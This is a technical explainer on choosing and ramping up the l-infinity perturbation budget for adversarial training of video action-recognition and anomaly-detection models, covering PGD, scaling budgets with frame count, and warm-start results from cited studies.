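# Choosing the l-infinity perturbation budget for adversarial training on video, and when to ramp it up

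## What the perturbation budget does in adversarial training on video

Adversarial training trains a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its input do not change its output. At each training step, an algorithm searches for a change that raises the network's error as much as possible, and the network then learns from the altered input with the correct label. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), caps how far the search may move any single pixel value. Researchers developed the method mainly on photographs, and it carries over to video, but ε must be chosen more carefully there.

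### What a budget of 8/255 permits

A video model takes as input a clip, which is a set of consecutive or sampled frames. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, write the clip as a T × H × W × C array, with T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, and C colour channels (three for ordinary video: red, green and blue). A clip of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels holds 16 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 2,408,448 values. Each value is a brightness level from 0 to 255, which most code divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. Papers use either scale for budgets, so ε = 8 in Kinfu and Vidal is the same budget as 8/255 elsewhere.

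If a pixel in one frame has red, green and blue values of 120, 64 and 3, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 0 to 11, since values can't go below zero. The attacker can do this to every pixel of every frame, with a different pattern in each frame. The budget limits the l-infinity norm of the perturbation, which is the largest absolute entry in the array, so changing one value by the full 8 levels doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Under a limit on the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, a larger change to one value would leave less room for the others. A clip has many more values than a single image of the same resolution, so the same l-infinity budget permits more change in total.

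Some video work uses budgets below 1/255, which is one level in 8-bit video. An 8-bit file stores only whole levels, so these budgets assume an attacker who can modify the array after decoding.

The budget also has an upper limit beyond which no classifier can be robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 on the 0–1 scale (127.5/255) can turn any image a uniform grey, which defeats any classifier. The same is true of a clip. Comparing pairs of clips gives a tighter limit. If two clips with different labels differ by no more than 2ε at every value, the midpoint between them is within the budget of both, and no model can label it correctly for both. At 8/255, the two clips would have to differ by no more than 16 levels at every value. Footage of two different actions almost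 always differs by more than that somewhere, so this limit is very unlikely to be the reason if training at 8/255 fails.

### The training objective and the attack inside it

Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem. For the l-infinity budget it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

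Here x is a clip, y is its correct label, and D is the distribution both come from. E is the average over D, in practice taken over batches of training clips. θ is the model's weights, and f_θ is the model with those weights. δ is the perturbation, an array of the same shape as the clip. L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label.

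In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that raises the loss most while the weights are held fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even at that worst δ. When ε = 0, the only allowed δ is zero, so the problem reduces to ordinary training.

A budget of 8/255 allows every perturbation that 4/255 allows, plus others, so for any given weights the inner maximum stays the same or rises as ε grows. A larger budget therefore never makes the training problem easier, and the formula does not guarantee that an optimiser starting from particular weights will make progress on it.

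Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which on a clip repeats this update:

$$\delta_{i+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta_i),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

δ_i is the perturbation after i steps. The gradient ∇_δ L gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount α, the step size. Π_ε is the projection back into the allowed set, and for the l-infinity budget it is plain clipping: an entry above ε becomes ε, and an entry below −ε becomes −ε. Implementations normally also clip the altered clip to the range 0–255. PGD-10 means ten such steps. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget, so that the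 search does not begin at the same place every time.

The red value in the earlier example starts at 120, with a perturbation of zero. If ε = 8, α = 2 and the gradient stays positive, four steps raise the perturbation to 8 and the red value to 128. A fifth step would take the perturbation to 10, but the projection returns it to 8. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step lowers the perturbation to 6.

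A budget ε describes an attack only together with the step size α and the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.5/255 from a start at zero get no further than 5/255, whatever the stated budget. The permitted interval is 2ε wide, so once α reaches 2ε, every step ends at +ε or −ε and the search can no longer settle on values in between. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes less computation, is the special case of a single step with α = ε.

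Each training update runs PGD on a batch of clips against the current weights, adds the resulting perturbations, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed clips, and updates the weights. The next batch gets fresh perturbations. Mądry and colleagues justify using the gradient at the perturbed input by Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum, but acknowledge that its conditions do not strictly hold, because common network layers are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. PGD-10 adds ten forward and backward passes to the one that ordinary training needs, so an update takes roughly eleven times as much computation, which makes a sweep over several budgets computationally demanding on video.

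### Training budget and test budget

The ε in the objective above is a training setting, tuned like a learning rate. A second ε is used when attacking the finished model to test its robustness, and it sets how much change the defender assumes an adversary can make. The two have the same symbol and units, and papers do not always specify which one they report.

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) fix a target perturbation budget for evaluation and treat the training budget as a separate value that may change from epoch to epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The standard practice they describe is fixed-budget training, which keeps the training budget equal to the target throughout.

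The argument for setting the training and test budgets equal is that training then minimises the quantity you will measure. But this assumes that training gets close to the best available weights, and that robustness on the training clips carries over to new ones. Where either assumption fails, another training budget may do better at the same test budget. Only experiments that vary the two budgets separately can settle that. Kinfu and Vidal train models at budgets of 4, 8 and 12 (out of 255) and test each at budgets from 0 to 15. Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) hold the test budget at 0.5/255 and vary the training budget from 0 to 2/255 in one experiment in *FrameShield*, a method for training robust anomaly detectors. Either design can separate the effect of the training budget from that of the attack's strength, which is impossible when each model is attacked only at its own training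 budget.

### Two video tasks and how to score them

In action recognition, the model gives one label to a whole clip, such as "archery" or "brushing teeth". Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered clips the model labels correctly. Ngnawé and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that the prediction stays correct under every perturbation within the test budget. An evaluator cannot try them all, so the published number is the share of clips the model still labels correctly under one particular attack. That number overstates robust accuracy whenever the attack misses a perturbation that would have caused an error.

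An attacker can leave the clip unchanged under any budget, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. It can only fall or stay level as the test budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Ngnawé and colleagues also report average accuracy over all test budgets from zero to the target, which they call expected robustness. This measure distinguishes models that reach similar accuracy at the target but differ on weaker attacks.

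The standard datasets for the task are small by current standards. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) contains 13,320 YouTube videos of 101 actions at 320 × 240 pixels and 25 frames per second. The videos average 7.21 seconds, or about 180 frames, so a 16-frame clip covers only part of a typical video. *HMDB51* has 6,849 videos from films and the web in 51 categories, according to Serre Lab's official page, though Soomro and colleagues list 6,766.

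*Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2017) describes video anomaly detection as finding events that do not conform to expected behaviour. The detector scores each frame, and a threshold on that score separates normal frames from abnormal ones. Nafez and colleagues score chunks of 16 frames and copy each score to all the frames in its chunk. They use weak supervision, meaning that the training labels indicate whether a video contains an anomaly but not when it happens.

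The usual metric here is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For example, if two anomalous frames score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal frames score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the anomalous frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

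An attack on such a detector targets its ranking of frames. At test time, Nafez and colleagues replace the loss in the PGD step with the anomaly score, pushing it up on normal frames and down on anomalous ones. A successful attack can reverse the ranking, so AUROC under attack may fall far below 50%. They also report AUROC in two versions, one over the whole test set and one over the anomalous videos alone. The second is stricter because a detector gets no credit for telling one video from another. On the first, a detector can do well by giving every frame of an anomalous video the same high score, without locating any event.

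Three surveillance datasets matter for the budget question. ShanghaiTech has 13 scenes. The survey *Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) lists its footage as 856 × 480 pixels at 24 frames per second, and its original split as 330 training and 107 test videos. That training set had only normal footage, so weakly supervised work reshuffles the videos to put some anomalies into training. *Localizing Anomalies from Weakly-Labeled Videos* (2020) introduced the traffic dataset TAD, which has 500 videos averaging 1,075 frames. Half the videos contain anomalies such as accidents and illegal turns. MSAD (Multi-Scene Anomaly Detection) mixes indoor and outdoor scenes, and Nafez and colleagues count 920 videos in it. The splits below come from Kinfu and Vidal for UCF-101 and from Nafez and colleagues for the surveillance datasets.

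| Dataset | Task | Training / test videos | Score, and its value for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | Action recognition | 9,537 / 3,783 | Accuracy, about 1% |
| HMDB-51 | Action recognition | Three predefined splits | Accuracy, about 2% |
| ShanghaiTech | Anomaly detection | 238 / 199 | AUROC, 50% |
| TAD | Anomaly detection | 400 / 100 | AUROC, 50% |
| MSAD | Anomaly detection | 480 / 440 | AUROC, 50% |

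### The choice, and the linear ramp

Anyone training a robust video model has to choose the training budget before knowing how the run will go. A budget that is too small leaves the model vulnerable to any attacker with a realistic test budget, but one that is too large may make the model useless even on unaltered clips, as Nafez and colleagues found with surveillance video. A model that fails on unaltered clips isn't robust either, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

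A ramp-up schedule is an attempt to get around the dilemma by starting small and raising the training budget as training proceeds. In its linear form the budget at epoch e is

$$\varepsilon(e) = \varepsilon_{\text{start}} + (\varepsilon_{\text{target}} - \varepsilon_{\text{start}})\cdot \frac{e}{E}$$

where E is the epoch at which the ramp reaches its target; after that the budget stays put. With a start of 1/255, a target of 8/255 and E = 20, the budget at epoch 5 is 1 + 7 × 5/20 = 2.75, that is, 2.75/255. Ngnawé and colleagues use a more general version that begins with a stretch of ordinary training at ε = 0, then rises linearly, then holds the target. A linear ramp from zero is their schedule with the first stretch removed, and fixed-budget training is what remains when the rise goes too.

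During a ramp, the step size has to change along with the budget. A fixed α of 2/255 is reasonable at a budget of 8/255, but at 1/255 it equals 2ε, so every PGD step jumps to the edge of the allowed range. If the ramp lasts the whole run, with E equal to the total number of epochs, the budget reaches its target only as training ends, and almost all of the model's updates use weaker attacks than the one the paper reports.

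## Converting a budget from images to clips

On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the most common l-infinity budget is 8/255, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). Work on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs usually fed to models at 224 × 224, often uses 4/255. Anyone moving to video has to decide whether to keep such a budget or shrink it.

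Nafez and colleagues argue for shrinking the image budget for video. They write that a video input often has at least 100 frames of 224 × 224 pixels, so perturbations tend to be substantial and can destabilise adversarial training. They cite Sharma and Chen (2018), but that paper is about attacks on an image classifier, with perturbations measured in the l1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), so the claim about video needs separate evidence.

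### How the total change grows with the input

Suppose an attacker moves every value in the input by the full budget, up or down. If the input has d values, the l2 length of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\varepsilon^2 + \dots + \varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

This is the longest perturbation the budget allows. Actual perturbations are usually somewhat shorter, because clipping pixel values to between 0 and 255 reduces some changes and PGD leaves others smaller than the budget allows.

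| Input | Values (d) | Budget | l2 length of a full perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
| Image, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |
| 16 frames, 112 × 112 | 602,112 | 8/255 | 24.3 |
| 16 frames, 224 × 224 | 2,408,448 | 0.5/255 | 3.0 |
| 16 frames, 224 × 224 | 2,408,448 | 1/255 | 6.1 |
| 16 frames, 224 × 224 | 2,408,448 | 2/255 | 12.2 |
| 100 frames, 224 × 224 | 15,052,800 | 0.5/255 | 7.6 |

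The 16-frame chunk at 1/255 matches the single image at 4/255 exactly, because √16 = 4. The last row uses Nafez and colleagues' figure of 100 frames, which overstates the problem for their network. The network scores each 16-frame chunk from that chunk's frames alone, so changing one chunk doesn't help the attacker with another.

Length matters only through its effect on the model's output. For a linear score, w · x, that effect is easy to compute. The attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, and the score moves by

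$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

With ε = 8/255 and every weight of size 0.01, changing one value moves the score by about 0.0003. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 0.96, and changing all 602,112 values of the 112 × 112 clip moves it by 189. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents this sum as the cleanest explanation of adversarial examples, since each coordinate contributes little but the total can exceed the classifier's margin.

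The example unrealistically holds the weights at 0.01 however large the input gets. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that standard initialisation gives a neuron's weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs. A typical weight then shrinks as 1/√d, and the sum grows as √d instead of d. If a model applies the same linear score to each of T frames and averages the results, the sum doesn't grow, because averaging divides each frame's weights by T and the l1 norm over all T frames equals that of a single frame. Going from one frame to T can therefore multiply the attacker's effect on the output by T, √T or 1, depending on how the model combines the frames.

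### Dividing by the square root of the number of frames

The usual way to turn the length calculation into a rule is to hold the l2 length at its value for a single image of the same resolution. If one frame has d values, the condition is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}\sqrt{T d} = \varepsilon_{\text{image}}\sqrt{d} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon_{\text{clip}} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{image}}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

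For 16 frames, 8/255 becomes 2/255 and 4/255 becomes 1/255. For 100 frames, 4/255 becomes 0.4/255. If the resolution also changes, the divisor is the square root of the ratio of the clip's input size to the image's.

This rule is a heuristic. The derivation doesn't show that l2 length decides whether training succeeds, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. A 16-frame chunk at 224 × 224 has 784 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the rule divides the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 by √784 = 28, giving about 0.29/255. Starting from 4/255 on ImageNet gives 1/255 for the same chunk. The results differ by a factor of 3.5 because image researchers don't hold l2 length constant either, as the first two rows of the table show.

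In fact there is a case for the opposite convention. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues convert budgets between norms with

$$\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p}$$

where ε_∞ is a constant that does not depend on dimension. An l2 budget (p = 2) therefore grows as √d, while the l-infinity budget stays put. Their reason is perceptual: this scaling preserves the average ratio between the length of the input and the length of the perturbation. Repeating a frame 16 times makes the perturbation four times as long, but it makes the clip four times as long too.

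*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) applies the same convention to images. When moving from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 inputs, it raises the l2 training radii from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.75 and 3.5. This factor of seven is the square root of the ratio of pixel counts, so it keeps the change per pixel the same. With the move, clean accuracy dropped unexpectedly in the larger models trained with the paper's own method, which the paper remedied by adding unperturbed images to the training loss. No comparison shows whether the larger radius caused the drop.

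### A clip of identical frames

A larger input does not in principle force a smaller l-infinity budget. If each image in a classification task is repeated T times to make a clip, the input has T times as many values, and a perturbation that uses the full budget at every value is √T times as long in l2. But the l-infinity distance between two clips is the same as between the original images, so two classes that were far enough apart for a given l-infinity budget still are.

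The best achievable robust accuracy is also unchanged. A robust image classifier can serve as a clip classifier by classifying the first frame and ignoring the rest. Any perturbation of the clip within ε perturbs that frame by at most ε, so the clip classifier is at least as robust as the image classifier. Conversely, an attacker can add the same image perturbation to every frame, so no clip classifier can be more robust than the image classifier you get by feeding it repeated copies of an image.

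The first half of the proof still works for real footage with motion. A 16-frame model can base its output on just one frame, so adding frames never lowers the best robust accuracy attainable at a fixed l-infinity budget. The best accuracy from one frame may be poor if that frame does not reveal the action (sitting down and standing up can share a frame), but the other frames can only help. This applies to the best possible classifier, which training may not find.

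In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove the spatial counterpart for MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They replace each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels and show that the fundamental limit on l2 robustness scales by b. The tolerable change per pixel is therefore the same at every size. In their experiments, classifiers on the enlarged digits were far more vulnerable without adversarial training, but with it, the l2 perturbation they withstood doubled each time the side of the image doubled, as the theorem predicts.

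Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 MNIST, which has 3,136 values per image, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that data complexity explains more of the difference between datasets than dimension does.

The same paper contains a theorem that seems to point the other way. It considers a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible inputs. A random member of that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

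$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives this form, which corrects a typo in the exponent. U_c is the peak density of the class, which is 1 if its images spread evenly over all possible inputs and larger if they cluster. If the change per pixel is fixed, the l2 distance ε grows as √d, and the probability approaches 1 unless U_c grows too.

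For an l-infinity budget the bound has the same form, but ε no longer grows with d. At ε = 8/255 the bound equals 1 − 5.06 U_c, which is negative because U_c is never below 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the budgets considered here. Shafahi and colleagues say their l-infinity bound is close to tight, so a better proof could not improve it much in general.

Even in l2, real images do not fit the assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies in three image datasets at 32 to 96 pixels per side, using at least 30,000 augmented images per class. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of values grew. With these estimates, the bound fell below zero.

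### Why trained networks can still get worse with size

If larger inputs don't make the best classifier worse, any harm must come from the classifier that training finds. A linear model trained by gradient descent on frozen clips, whose frames are all identical, shows how this can happen. Training never adjusts the part of the weights that responds to differences between frames, because the clips contain no such differences. That part keeps its random initial values, and an attacker can exploit it by perturbing each frame differently.

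*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), a theoretical paper, argues more generally that as the gap widens between the number of input values and the number of directions in which the data really vary, weaker l2 and l-infinity attacks are enough to fool the trained model. Its example is images whose resolution is higher than their detail requires. Near-duplicate frames are a natural analogue in video.

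Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for deep networks. To first order, an l-infinity attack raises the loss by ε times the l1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. For common feedforward networks at initialisation, this norm grows as √d, almost regardless of architecture. The proof assumes standard random weights and does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output and are common in video models. Average pooling also dampens the gradients, which suggests that a model that averages over time may be less vulnerable.

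To test trained networks, they then enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained one network for each combination of image size and training budget, all with the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, vulnerability still grew as √d. With larger PGD training budgets, this growth slowed and eventually disappeared, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then essentially the same at every size. Accuracy at a given l-infinity training budget was also the same at every size, which is evidence against shrinking the budget merely because the input has more values.

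The result is limited by its small test attack, which moved each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range (about 0.2/255), less than any budget in the table above. The gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew as √d. A model can therefore seem robust on its training clips but still be vulnerable on new ones.

### Experiments with real detail

Unlike copied pixels, real high-resolution images and real extra frames add information. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a second experiment on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 × 256 and at reduced sizes. PGD training gave a much better trade-off at full resolution than at the reduced sizes.

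Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found a less favourable pattern. They trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures, at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Some networks had adversarial training, some had JPEG compression or denoising applied to their inputs, and some had no defence. They measured the mean squared change per value at which an l2 attack makes a network misclassify 90% of the images it otherwise classifies correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels, this threshold for the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 for food and over 20 for the generated pictures.

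The square roots of these figures are on the same scale as ε. The tolerated root-mean-square change fell from 4.5/255 to 1.9/255 for food (a factor of 2.4), from 6.6/255 to 1.7/255 for seeds (a factor of 3.9), and from 2.2/255 to 0.45/255 for generated pictures (a factor of 4.8). The input had grown 39-fold, so the change would have fallen by a factor of 6.25 if the tolerated l2 length had stayed constant. The best networks therefore tolerated less change per pixel as the input grew, but a larger l2 length.

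This pattern doesn't always hold, though. On the generated pictures, where the task is to identify the program that made each image, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost a factor of 15. The study also used only l2 attacks, and its adversarial training stopped each attack at the first misclassification instead of using up a fixed budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry and data or from network architecture.

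Two studies with l-infinity budgets suggest that the effect of resolution depends on the size of ε:

- *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) resized CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images and tested defences that clean up the input before classification. Larger images did better at small budgets but lost accuracy faster as the budget rose. In one CIFAR-100 test with JPEG compression, the smallest images were the most robust at 16/255. One defence on ImageNet was an exception, with 224 × 224 images ahead at every budget from 2/255 to 16/255.
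- Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, took networks adversarially trained at 224 pixels and varied the resolution at test time. At the smaller budgets, robust accuracy improved above 224 pixels. At 8/255, it was worse at both 288 and 320 than at 224.

A plausible explanation is that extra detail raises clean accuracy, which helps against weak attacks, while the attack gains strength faster on the larger input. More frames might have the same effect, but neither study tests this.

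There is less evidence about frames themselves. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on video classifiers, found that several older models resisted attacks comparatively well despite lower accuracy on clean videos. One of them, TSN, averages predictions from frames sampled across the video. The paper suggests that how a model combines evidence across frames matters more than whether it is a convolutional network or a transformer. This fits the averaging calculation above, but the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of frames.

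### Choosing a range to sweep

The conversion can narrow the search for a budget, but it can't pick one. The image budget is a sensible upper end for the range, since extra frames alone do not make it unattainable. The constant-l2 value is a first guess at the lower end. For a 16-frame chunk at 224 × 224 and an ImageNet budget of 4/255, the range is 1/255 to 4/255.

The sweep needs to extend below the converted range because Nafez and colleagues found 1/255 too large for their surveillance model, even though that budget has the same l2 length as 4/255 on an ImageNet image. Testing 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 (out of 255) covers the range and one value below it in four runs. Halving makes more sense than equal steps because the competing conversions differ by factors. Going from 16 to 32 frames changes the constant-l2 value by a factor of only 1.4, which is less than one step of the sweep.

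The PGD step size should shrink with the budget, as it should in a ramp. With α = ε/4, PGD-10 can move a pixel's perturbation from −ε to ε in eight of its ten steps at every budget in the sweep.

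## Training from random weights at a large budget

Even when a robust classifier exists at a given budget, training may not find it. The first clear case came from MNIST: *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) cites Sharma and Chen (2018) for the observation that adversarial training there does no better than random guessing at l-infinity budgets of 0.4 or more.

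A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, far above the budgets discussed so far for video. The digits are almost entirely black and white, so they tolerate much larger changes than ordinary footage. But the same failure appears on photographs at a much lower budget, and its causes may apply to video too.

### A training loss that stops falling

Shaeiri and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST at a range of fixed budgets, for 30 epochs each. Above about 0.35, the loss on attacked training images did not fall properly. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the same thing happened above about 16/255. Poor generalisation can't explain this, because the loss was measured on training images.

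A network that ignores its input and assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. A run whose loss stays near that value has learned nothing. For the 101 classes of UCF-101, the value is ln 101, or about 4.62.

Training at 0.4 still failed when the researchers tried a different random initialisation, batch sizes from 16 to 10,000, a larger network (ResNet-18) and different PGD settings. It also failed with both stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and when they started from a network trained on unaltered images. Training on single-step attacks lowered the loss, but the resulting robustness was false (a later section covers this).

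However, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, did train a network on MNIST at a fixed budget of 0.4. It reached 98.4% clean accuracy and 80.4% robust accuracy under the strongest of their attacks. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the lowest rate that Shaeiri and colleagues tried. They also trained for longer and used smaller attack steps, so the learning rate may not fully explain the result. Still, the threshold of 0.35 evidently depends on the training settings as well as the data. If a video model fails at some budget, a much lower learning rate is worth trying before ruling that budget out.

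### How large a budget the best classifier can withstand

Shaeiri and colleagues also worked out a case in which the best robust classifier is known exactly. There are two classes of images, each with a template, and every pixel is −1 or 1. Each pixel of an image matches its class's template with a fixed probability, independently of the other pixels.

Without an attack, the best classifier chooses the template that matches more pixels. Only pixels where the two templates differ help it choose. If each pixel matches the correct template with probability 80%, the classifier is wrong 10.4% of the time with three useful pixels and 5.8% with five.

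When every pixel is −1 or 1, an l-infinity attack with a budget below 1 can't change any pixel's sign. The best classifier therefore keeps its full accuracy, however many pixels there are, because it can recover the original image by rounding each pixel to −1 or 1. This agrees with the earlier argument about extra frames. At a budget of 1, the uniform-grey limit (0.5 on the 0–1 scale), the attacker can set every pixel to 0.

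MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a budget of 0.4 should be attainable there, and the failures at 0.4 look like failures of optimisation. Full accuracy right up to 0.5 can't be expected on ordinary video, because intermediate brightness levels carry information that rounding to black or white would destroy.

Shaeiri and colleagues also prove that finding the most robust classifier is NP-hard in general, even with complete knowledge of the data distribution. This means no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof concerns worst cases, so it doesn't show which budgets will be hard on a particular dataset.

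### Why a large budget makes optimisation harder

Liu and colleagues first prove that above some budget, the best linear classifier has all its weights at zero and gives the same output for every input.

With two classes, the threshold is easy to calculate. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the score be w · x. As the previous section showed, an attacker can move this score by ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial loss is

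$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\right)$$

Moving the weights away from zero lowers the average loss only if the average of y w · x is greater than ε‖w‖₁. With equally common classes, that average can't exceed ‖w‖₁ times half the largest per-pixel difference between the two class averages. If the class averages differ by at most 20/255 at every pixel, the best linear classifier at a budget of 10/255 or more has zero weights, so its output doesn't depend on the input.

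Class averages are usually much closer together than individual images or clips, so a linear model fails at a much lower budget than the best classifier would. This result doesn't apply to deep networks. But their random initial weights are usually close to zero, and Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a large budget would keep the weights near zero.

During the first 2,000 updates of training on CIFAR-10, runs with larger budgets had smaller gradients and smaller weight changes, and their error on attacked training images fell more slowly.

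In extreme cases the network stops learning. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image, no gradient reaches the layers before it, and the layers after it receive the same input for every image. Liu and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks at large budgets.

A second difficulty arises because the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single input x = 1, a single weight θ, and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)). Ordinary training lowers this loss by making θ increasingly negative.

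With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can choose any x from 0.4 to 1.6. The worst choice is 1.6 when θ is positive and 0.4 when it is negative. The slope of the loss therefore jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 as θ passes through zero. With a budget of 1.2, the range is −0.2 to 2.2, and the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. The loss now rises as θ moves away from zero in either direction, so the best weight is zero.

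For a general network, they prove that

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

Here L_ε is the adversarial loss at budget ε, and θ₁ and θ₂ are two settings of the weights. The constants L_θθ and L_θx limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. When the two settings are almost identical, the first term is nearly zero, but the second remains. Their worst perturbations can still be up to 2ε apart, so their gradients can be quite different. The paper calls this gradient scattering.

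The inequality gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that scattering is severe in practice. Measurements on CIFAR-10 give more direct evidence. During the last 2,000 updates, the gradients were almost zero in ordinary training, but in adversarial training they were larger at larger budgets. The final weights also lay in more sharply curved regions of the loss.

Shaeiri and colleagues looked at the loss along a straight line between the initial and final weights:

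$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{initial}} + t\,\theta_{\text{final}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

They calculated the adversarial loss at 200 points along this line, on a batch of 512 training images. When training started from random weights, the curve was convex for ordinary training and small budgets, but became non-convex as the budget grew towards 0.4. When training started from a network already trained at 0.3, the curve was close to convex even at the larger budget. The loss measured at the old budget of 0.3 also stayed low along the whole line, so the weights remained robust to the smaller attacks.

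A straight line shows only a small part of the loss surface, and training doesn't follow it. Even so, these results suggest why starting with a small budget could help. The network gets larger gradients early on and can leave the region where its output doesn't depend on its input. By the time the budget is large, the network already has useful features. But raising the budget gradually shouldn't remove the scattering at the end of training, because the final budget is the same.

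### Starting from a model trained at a smaller budget

The simplest way to start small is a warm start, where a model is trained at a modest budget and then continues from those weights at a larger one. Shaeiri and colleagues continued for only five epochs. On MNIST, raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 gave 98% clean accuracy and 90% robust accuracy at 0.4. A model trained only at 0.3 had the same clean accuracy but 15% robust accuracy at 0.4.

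Their results on CIFAR-10 were less impressive. The robust figures below are for PGD with 200 steps.

| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 8/255 | Tested at 16/255 | Tested at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

The warm start to 16/255 raised robust accuracy at that budget by 14 points and lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. With the warm start to 32/255, the loss fell, but the model was hardly usable. It classified only a third of unaltered images correctly, and its 16% robust accuracy at 32/255 was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Even at a test budget of 16/255, it did worse than the model trained for 16/255.

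The table has no model trained at a fixed 16/255 from random weights, so it doesn't show whether the warm start was necessary. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) later made that comparison in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 100-step GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient-based attack.

| Training | Clean | Tested at 8/255 | Tested at 16/255 |
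|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% |
| Fixed 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Warm start to 16/255 | 72.0% | 49.2% | 23.0% |

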